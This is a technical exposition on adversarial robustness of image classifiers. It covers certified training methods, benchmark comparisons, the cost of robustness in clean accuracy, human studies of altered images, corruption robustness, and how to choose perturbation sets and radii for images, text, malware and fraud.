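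Single decision trees are much easier to check exactly. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, for example whether x₁ is above 0.55, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box-shaped cell. To check an input, we follow both branches whenever its perturbation box has values on both sides of a threshold. The leaves we reach are those whose cells overlap the perturbation box, so the input passes exactly when they all have the true label. The work is at most proportional to the size of the tree. When many trees vote, we have to consider combinations of leaves, and exact checking becomes hard again.

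### Closing the gap between attack and proof

After ordinary adversarial training, the attack's lower bound on a network's risk and the proof's upper bound can be so far apart that the risk is almost completely undetermined. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) compares such networks with others of the same design that he trained to be easy to certify. The verifier had up to ten minutes per image. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images of CIFAR-10, so the ranges for the risk are approximate.

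| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Right under AutoAttack | Certified | Range for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% | 27% to 99% |
| 2/255 | For certificates | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% | 29% to 36% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% | 58% to 100% |
| 8/255 | For certificates | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% | 63% to 64% |

The 0% for the adversarially trained network means that the verifier could not finish a proof for any image in time, not that the network fails on every image. At the larger radius, training for certificates makes it possible to determine the risk to within about a percentage point, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 23 points and makes the network do worse under attack.

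The basic form of certified training computes the loss from the interval limits. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.15, it would treat the input as if its score were −0.15 and change the weights until the limit became positive. This penalises the excess width of the intervals as well as real errors, which restricts the network and lowers its clean accuracy. Tighter limits have less excess width, but networks trained with them have generally done worse. Researchers attribute this to a less smooth loss that is harder to minimise.

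Newer methods apply interval arithmetic to only a small part of the box. One of them, SABR, first searches for a harmful point, then applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box that contains the point and lies within the full box. In the example, the search would find the corner (0.45, 0.65), where the score is 0.25. A box of radius 0.03 around (0.48, 0.62) includes that corner. Within this smaller box, z₁ is at least 0.25 and z₂ is always negative, so the lower limit is 0.25. This equals the true minimum over the full box, so training no longer penalises an error that doesn't exist.

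A bound computed on the small box may miss errors elsewhere in the full box, so a verifier still has to check the full box after training. Another method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the loss at the attacked point and the interval loss for the full box. In both methods, adjusting one number gradually shifts training from attack-based to proof-based.

### The best certified results

Since the start of 2025, refinements of these methods have produced the highest certified accuracies for ordinary ReLU networks. Melis and colleagues, like De Palma, train the certified network to imitate the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher". *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tunes existing methods more thoroughly.

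| Images | Radius | Result | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Melis and colleagues | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | 1/255 | De Palma | 28.6% | 14.1% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, progress on these networks has nearly stopped. Kaulen and colleagues obtained 35.35% with the basic interval method from 2019. The newest result is half a percentage point higher, about the standard error of one such score on 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy has improved a little more.

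The published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on a fifth of the training images. At radius 2/255, the resulting models always had a worse combination of clean and certified accuracy. Each certificate is still valid for the image it covers, but the share of test images certified overstates the share to expect among new images.

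A different design does better at 8/255. If a box change of size ε can move each of a network's scores by at most Lε, the lead of the winning label can shrink by at most 2Lε. The prediction is then stable for every radius below

lead / (2L)

Networks with a known limit L are called Lipschitz-bounded, and they produce this certificate in a single run. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the certified radius is 0.05. SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used additional images from a generative model to reach 41.78%, which is higher than any of the 2025 and 2026 results above.

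Most Lipschitz-bounded networks limit the effect of Euclidean changes instead, and their certificates give weak guarantees for boxes. A network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) has certificates for 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Spread evenly over 3,072 features, that distance allows a change of only 0.65/255 per feature. Under attack in the box of radius 8/255, the network classifies 21.0% of the images correctly.

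### What does robustness cost in clean accuracy?

A conflict between robustness and accuracy can exist in principle, but how much accuracy current robust models lose has to be measured. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with ordinary models. His main comparison matches each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. Of the 186 models, 166 are for boxes:

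| Images and radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean loss against matched models | The same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

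The other 20 models are for Euclidean changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where the mean loss is 3.50 points.

The averages include models from as early as 2018. The most robust model for each kind of image is much better on both measures:

| Images and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

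On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, and the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on clean images. The gap in clean accuracy between the two kinds of model is larger on CIFAR-100 (21 points) and ImageNet (12 points).

About half of the pairs in the matched comparison are approximate matches. For many of the large networks that researchers train for robustness, nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinary version, so Bunzel uses a related network instead. For example, he compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has a clean accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary version of the larger network would probably be more accurate, so this substitution tends to understate the loss of clean accuracy.

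On CIFAR-100, an approximate match appears to have caused an error in the opposite direction. Bunzel puts the most robust model there 20.21 points below its match, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is the smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier task with a tenth as many classes. The 13.96-point figure from exact matches is therefore more credible than the overall figure of 17.47 points, although it rests on only ten models.

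Even exact matches differ in more than robustness. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional training data, which the matched ordinary models generally lacked. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose ordinary models trained with an older recipe when a better one was available. Both differences make the measured loss of clean accuracy smaller than it would be if developers trained the same network on the same data, once for robustness and once without it.

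### Can larger models close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much robustness on CIFAR-10 would improve with more computation. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images from generative models, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. E is lower when the artificial images are more realistic.

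The formula has proved useful for planning. It implied that an earlier leading model, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59%. A larger run on 500 million images reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The 75.28% model in Bunzel's comparison has the same design but was modified after training.

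Extrapolated far beyond these sizes, the formula predicts a limit of near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. People reached roughly the same level in a small study by the same team. Coming close to this limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

The 10³⁰ figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest training runs used on the order of 10²¹ operations. It also holds only for the same kind of network and training method. A better method could change the constants, which is why Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms instead of more computation. Published records show little sign of such a change so far. The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, and in October 2026 Brau and colleagues still named Bartoldson and colleagues' result, rounded to 74%,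 as the state of the art.

### Recovering clean accuracy

Some of the measured loss in clean accuracy comes from poor tuning. Kaulen and colleagues found settings for CROWN-IBP, an older certified training method, that earlier researchers had missed. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, these settings raised clean accuracy from 67.6% to 76.3% and certified accuracy from 57.1% to 60.9%.

Learning from an adversarially trained teacher gives smaller gains. In De Palma's experiments, it raised the clean accuracy of certified networks by about 2.5 points on Tiny ImageNet and one point on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, without lowering certified accuracy. The teacher has to be robust, but imitating it on clean images alone is not enough. When Melis and colleagues trained a network this way, its clean accuracy rose by about two points at radius 8/255, but its accuracy under attack fell from 42% to below 1%.

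Another approach is to take a weighted average of the probabilities predicted by a robust model and an ordinary one. Suppose the robust model has a weight of 0.8 and the ordinary model 0.2. On a difficult clean image, the robust model may give a wrong label 0.1 more probability than the right one, while the ordinary model gives the right label 0.9 more. The mixture then picks the right label, because 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 is more than 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

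Under attack, the ordinary model may be completely wrong and give another label a probability of 1. This adds at most 0.2 to that label's probability in the mixture, so the mixture still predicts the true label if the robust model's lead for it is above 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 everywhere in the box. The mixture may misclassify images on which the robust model is right but has a smaller lead. Mixing therefore works best if the robust model has high confidence where it is right and low confidence where it is wrong.

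MixedNUTS, a method of this kind from 2024, adjusts the robust model's confidence before mixing and needs no further training. It loses the least clean accuracy among the box-robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison. Its clean accuracy of about 95.2% is 4.27 points below that of the best ordinary model, while the most robust model is 5.90 points below. Every prediction requires running both networks.

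## Does a box match the corruptions that matter?

The usefulness of a robustness score depends on how well the box matches real corruption. The usual CIFAR-10 box lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to 8/255. It can fail to match real corruption in two ways, possibly both at once. It may include pictures that now seem to show something else, so that the classifier must give a label people would call wrong. It may also leave out ordinary damage, such as blur, that leaves the picture recognisable.

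### Altered digits that people read differently

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changed labels in the boxes around MNIST's handwritten digits. They altered 100 test images automatically:

1. Take a test image, say an 8.
2. Search the training images of other digits, slightly rotated or shifted, for the one closest to it.
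3. Move the 8 towards that image, using the whole radius.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the answers gave the same new label.

| Images | Radius | Share that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
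| Unaltered | 0 | 0% |
| Altered automatically | 0.3 | 21% |
| Altered by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Altered automatically | 0.4 | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

One published model had certificates for 87% of the MNIST test images at radius 0.4. On the automatically altered images, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. A model that never changed its answer would score about the same, since people changed theirs on 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of those altered by hand. The certificates are mathematically correct, but they guarantee that the model returns the original label, which people no longer see in many of these images.

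Undefended networks did better by this measure than adversarially trained ones. Among the images that people labeled differently after a change of radius 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label on 33% and an adversarially trained one on none. Agreement with people fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

Clean test images don't reveal this problem because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost black and white, so the dataset has few of the ambiguous shapes that people write. A network can therefore rely on clues that hold only in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is probably a poor sign of an 8 in handwriting generally. In MNIST it predicts an 8 fairly well, even when each pixel can change by up to 0.4.

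These radii are large. At 0.5, an adversary can turn every image the same grey, so label changes at 0.4 are unsurprising. The result for 0.3 matters more because researchers commonly train and certify MNIST models at that radius.

### Attacked photographs

The CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is about a tenth as large, but label changes occur there too. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three researchers from the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three researchers later labelled the clean versions too.

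On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. If they had also been right on the 7,371 images that the network got right under attack, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure.

The estimate is probably somewhat high. The people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions too. About a third of their errors would therefore have occurred without any attack. A stricter count also supports a lower figure. The team called an image valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same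 wrong label. The others showed no clear object.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. So label changes explain well under half of its failures.

The study used only three labellers, all from the team that built the network, and covered one network and one kind of image. The attacks were designed to fool the network, not people, so other points in the boxes might mislead people more often, including points around the images that nobody checked. The problem is clearly worse at larger radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

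### Is the original label still the right answer?

One can reply, as in the bonus example, that the original label is still correct. If dust on a scanner makes the 8 on a cheque look like a 3, the bank should still pay the amount written with the 8.

This reply holds for the cheque but fails when the correct decision depends on the input as received. If someone edits a picture, a filter that hides violent pictures from children should classify the edited version, because that is the one they will see.

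Even for the cheque, the bank must consider how often each explanation is true. Suppose that, among a million cheques, 50 contain a careless 3 that looks exactly like the damaged 8, and only 5 contain the damaged 8 itself. Reading this shape as an 8 causes 50 mistakes, while reading it as a 3 causes 5. Corrupted-instance risk counts the careless 3s as clean inputs if the data distribution includes them. If a tidy dataset leaves them out, a classifier can get an excellent score by reading the shape as an 8, even though that is usually wrong in practice.

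The reply also assumes that real corruption can produce the altered image, but dust, for example, rarely changes a digit stroke by stroke. If neither accidents nor opponents make such changes, resisting them has no benefit and may leave a classifier unable to read unusual handwriting.

### Ordinary damage outside the box

Shifting an image by one pixel can move it outside any useful box. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 1 when shifted one pixel to the right, so the third pixel changes by the full brightness range. A box around the original row that contains the shifted one must have a radius of at least 1, so it contains every possible image.

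*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* gives an example with a photograph of rose hips. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours each change some pixel by 240/255, thirty times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, but the fruit remains easy to recognise. A different change of the same size turns the picture into another class, so no radius can include the harmless changes without also including the harmful one.

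A guarantee for the box therefore doesn't cover such damage, but training for the box may still help against it. The standard test is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as fog and snow) and digital effects (such as compression and contrast).

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that whether adversarial training helps against common corruptions depends on the training radius. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 74.5% after ordinary training, 82.7% after adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. A larger radius reduces clean accuracy more, and a network that does worse on clean images tends to do worse on corrupted ones. The radius that gives the most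 robustness in the box is therefore a poor choice against weather and blur.

The benefit was also limited to small images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, box training at the best radius raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 47.7%. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image operations, reached 59.3% on the same corrupted images with an added penalty for inconsistent predictions, and 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C.

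The averages hide large differences between corruptions. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, report these error rates for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.8% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 26.2% |
| Adversarial, in a box | 13.9% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
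| AdversarialAugment | 6.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 4.6% | 8.8% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 8.9% |

Box training halves the error under noise and also reduces it under blur, but increases it under weather corruptions. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training, noise training and a third method all did worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast corruptions. Fog changes many pixels in the same direction and weakens the differences between them, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on small independent changes to handle this.

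The other two methods in the table damage training images by passing them through distorted image-processing networks. DeepAugment distorts the networks by fixed rules, while AdversarialAugment, Calian and colleagues' own method, searches for the distortion that harms the classifier most. AdversarialAugment's average error of 15.5% is well below the 23.6% after box training, but the two methods in the last row reach 8.0% without any search. Adding the search to them lowers this only to 7.8%.

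Random noise from a box helps even less than adversarial training. Robustness to small independent changes mostly carries over to other changes of that kind. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of network on random changes from sets of different shapes and tested them on 19 corruptions, 15 of which are not forms of noise. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training on noise from a box of radius 0.02 lowered the average error by 2.7 percentage points overall, but by only 0.3 on the 15 non-noise corruptions. On Tiny ImageNet, box noise of radius 0.04 raised the error on those 15 by 2.2 points.

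### Testing shifts and rotations directly

For shifts and rotations, developers can limit the movement instead of the change to each pixel. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) measures robustness by looking for the smallest geometric transformation that changes a classifier's prediction and averaging its size over many images.

Such sets have few dimensions, so testers can search them much more thoroughly than a box. Rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps, combined with shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, give 61 × 49 = 2,989 versions of an image, and a computer can check them all. This is not a certificate, because it skips the angles between steps, but it is far more complete than any search among the 2³⁰⁷² corners of a CIFAR-10 box.

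### Text, malware and fraud

A box makes little sense for text. If the words in a dictionary were numbered, adding 1 to a word's number would give an unrelated word. Developers can instead list the allowed edits, such as typing errors or replacing a word with a synonym. A sentence of 20 words with five synonyms each has 4,851 versions with at most two replacements, few enough to check one by one. With no limit on replacements, it has 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 quadrillion.

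Both mismatches also occur in text. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" is a single edit, but it reverses the meaning. People can find such edits easily, and Tramèr and colleagues mention a study that asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. A paraphrase may replace every word and still keep the meaning. Nobody can list all the paraphrases of a sentence, so testers have to generate some and check that each means the same as the original, which can expose failures but can't rule them out.

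In malware detection, the opponent can often move a feature in only one direction. The author of a malicious program can add harmless functions, but can't remove the code that does the damage. Suppose a linear detector adds up weighted counts of the functions in a program, and a high score means "malicious". If no weight is negative, adding functions can never lower the score, so the detector resists any number of additions. It loses some clean accuracy if certain functions are evidence that a program is harmless. A box around the counts would also require robustness to removals that would break the malware.

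For fraud, the natural limit is often money. Suppose changing feature i by one unit costs the fraudster cᵢ, and he gains G if he gets through. He will then spend at most G on all the features together. Against a linear score with weights wᵢ, he does best to spend it all on the feature with the largest effect per unit of cost:

largest drop with a shared budget = G × the largest |wᵢ|/cᵢ

A box with sides G/cᵢ would let him spend the full amount on every feature at once:

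largest drop in the box = G × (|w₁|/c₁ + … + |w_d|/c_d)

If an attacker has a shared budget and gets the same effect per unit of it from each of 20 features, the box overstates his power by a factor of 20. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) describes sets of allowed changes that combine a shared budget with a separate limit for each part of the input. These sets can also include changes that use none of the budget, such as rotating a molecule.

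### Radii that depend on the input or the direction

A single radius can't suit all inputs, because some lie closer to another class than others. In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) point out that this is true even for a perfect classifier. They propose dividing the distance at which the classifier fails on each input by a measure of how easy that input is. For logistic regression with two labels, this measure is the log-odds that the classifier assigns to the true label.

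Suppose the weights have a Euclidean length of 2. An input whose true label gets a probability of 90% has log odds of 2.2 and fails at a Euclidean distance of 1.1. At 99%, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Dividing the distance by the log odds gives 0.5 both times, so the score no longer depends on whether the test set contains easy or hard inputs. This makes comparisons between classifiers fairer. But the score uses the classifier's own confidence to define which inputs are easy, so it doesn't show where the true label changes.

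*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* estimates this from the training data. The paper's measure, called projected displacement, works as follows:

1. Select up to 50 representative training images from each class.
2. For an input x, draw an arrow from x to every selected image with a different label.
3. For a change to x, measure how far it goes along each arrow, and divide by half the arrow's length.
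4. Take the largest result, or zero if the change moves away from all the other images.

With a threshold of 1, a change is allowed if it goes no more than halfway towards any selected image of another class. Suppose x is at (0, 0) and the only such image is at (4, 0). A change to (1, 0) scores 0.5 and is allowed, while a change to (3, 0) scores 1.5 and is not. A change to (0, 10) scores 0 and is allowed, because it is perpendicular to the line from x to the other image.

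The researchers tested the measure on ImageNet with 30 kinds of corruption at five severities, all of which they treated as harmless. For harmful changes, they replaced an image with one from another class. Measured by box distance, many of the corruptions were as large as the replacements, so no radius separated the two groups. Projected displacement separated most of the corruptions from the replacements, about as well as DreamSim, a measure trained on human judgements of similarity. It gave high scores to severe weather and digital corruptions, which often remove most of the information in a picture.

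The allowed set is also convenient because it has flat sides and no dents, so existing attacks need only small modifications to search it. Its main weakness is that it depends on the selected images. A person can turn a 3 into a 5 with a few strokes in a direction that no arrow covers, and the change would then count as harmless under the measure. Replacing a whole photograph is also much easier to detect than the subtle alterations in the two human studies.

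No distance measure can completely solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that puts every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, a developer could classify perfectly by giving each input the label of its nearest labelled example.

### Combining several sets

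Another fix is to require the correct label on a union of sets, such as a small box, all rotations up to 10 degrees and several strengths of blur. The risk for the union is at least the largest of the separate risks and at most their sum. If 30% of inputs fail in the box and 20% fail under rotation, between 30% and 50% fail in the union of those two sets. Testers still have to check combinations of changes, because a picture that is classified correctly after a rotation or a brightness change alone may be misclassified after both.

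Training on several kinds of change at once seems to help. In the experiments with random noise, Siedel and colleagues also trained on a mixture of box noise, noise with limited Euclidean length, and noise that turns some values fully dark or bright. On the two CIFAR datasets, the mixture lowered the average error by 13 percentage points, and by 4.8 on the corruptions that are not noise, while clean error rose by 1.8 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the reductions were only 2.8 and 0.7 points.

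Training on a union can also make a network less likely to ignore real differences. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to box training on MNIST, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. But the networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended one, because the box still contained harmful changes.

### Changing the target

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) keeps the box but changes what the model should predict inside it. Suppose 90% of inputs like x have label +, but only 60% of inputs like the altered x′ do. Standard adversarial training pushes the model's prediction at x′ towards 90%, the figure for x. With the paper's method, SCORE, the target at x′ is 60%. The best possible prediction is then the true probability at every point, so with unlimited data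 the target doesn't conflict with clean accuracy.

Nobody knows the true probabilities at x′, so developers can't minimise this loss directly. If C is the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the box, and a proper distance measures the differences, then

|standard loss − C| ≤ SCORE loss ≤ standard loss + C

Lowering the standard loss therefore helps at first. Once that loss falls below C, the model's predictions vary less than the truth does, and further training can make the SCORE loss worse. C is unknown for real images.

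In practice, Pang and colleagues replace the usual measure of error with a squared difference. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, the change raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.4%. The gain is useful, but it may come from the squared error rather than from the new definition.

SCORE doesn't solve the problem of changed labels either. It assumes that the most likely label stays the same throughout the box, so it tests models against the original label, as usual. The human study of attacked photographs suggests that this assumption fails for several percent of CIFAR-10 images. Like error-region risk, SCORE's target suits real changes better than faulty readings.

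### Declining to answer

When an altered input could have come from originals with different labels, a classifier can abstain and pass the case to a person. In the earlier example with five inputs on a line and a radius of 0.5, every classifier that always answers must risk one error in five. A classifier that abstains wherever boxes with opposite labels overlap makes no errors, but the adversary can force it to abstain on three of the five inputs (0.2, 1.0 and 1.5). Abstaining is better in the worst case only if an abstention is less than a third as bad as an error.

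Abstention suits images that have become unreadable, like the 61% of invalid CIFAR-10 images in which people saw no clear object. It helps less with a clear picture of the wrong thing, which shows no sign that caution is needed. An opponent may also want the delay caused by human review, since sending thousands of borderline cases to a small team of reviewers can stop the whole service without causing any wrong labels.

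### Choosing the radius

Many published radii are conventions. Researchers often justify 8/255 as a change that people can't see, although Siedel and colleagues note that an exact threshold for this is hard to defend. They derived an alternative, 27/255, from the distances between CIFAR-10 classes. But this is slightly larger than the 25/255 at which people already misread altered images, and it doesn't indicate what corruption a camera or an opponent will produce.

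Developers can choose a better radius by basing it on the source of the corruption. For a sensor, they can compare its readings with those of a more accurate instrument and choose a limit that the error rarely exceeds. With several sensors, the chances of exceeding each limit add up to at most δ, the probability that the guarantee on the error rate must allow for. For an opponent, the limit is the largest change that is still worth making to succeed. If sensor error and an opponent both affect the same feature, the radius for that feature is the sum of their limits.

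Suppose an insurer gives a €150 discount to people who drive at most 10,000 km a year. 99% of its records for honest drivers are within 200 km of the true distance. Other drivers understate their distance. Each 1,000 km of understatement raises the chance that an audit catches them by 2 percentage points, and getting caught costs €2,000 in total. The expected cost is €40 per 1,000 km, so cheating pays only up to 150/40 = 3.75 thousand km.

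A driver whose true distance is x can therefore have a recorded distance anywhere from x − 3,950 to x + 200 km. The range extends further below x because nobody gains by overstating. Two drivers can have the same record only if their true distances are at most 4,150 km apart, compared with 7,900 km for a symmetric box of radius 3,950. The insurer should add 1% to the resulting risk for larger recording errors, plus the share of drivers who cheat even when it doesn't pay.

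The insurer can also change the limit. If it doubles the number of audits, and so the chance of catching each false report, cheating pays only up to 1,875 km. Drivers whose true distances differ by more than 2,275 km then can't look the same, whatever classifier the insurer uses.
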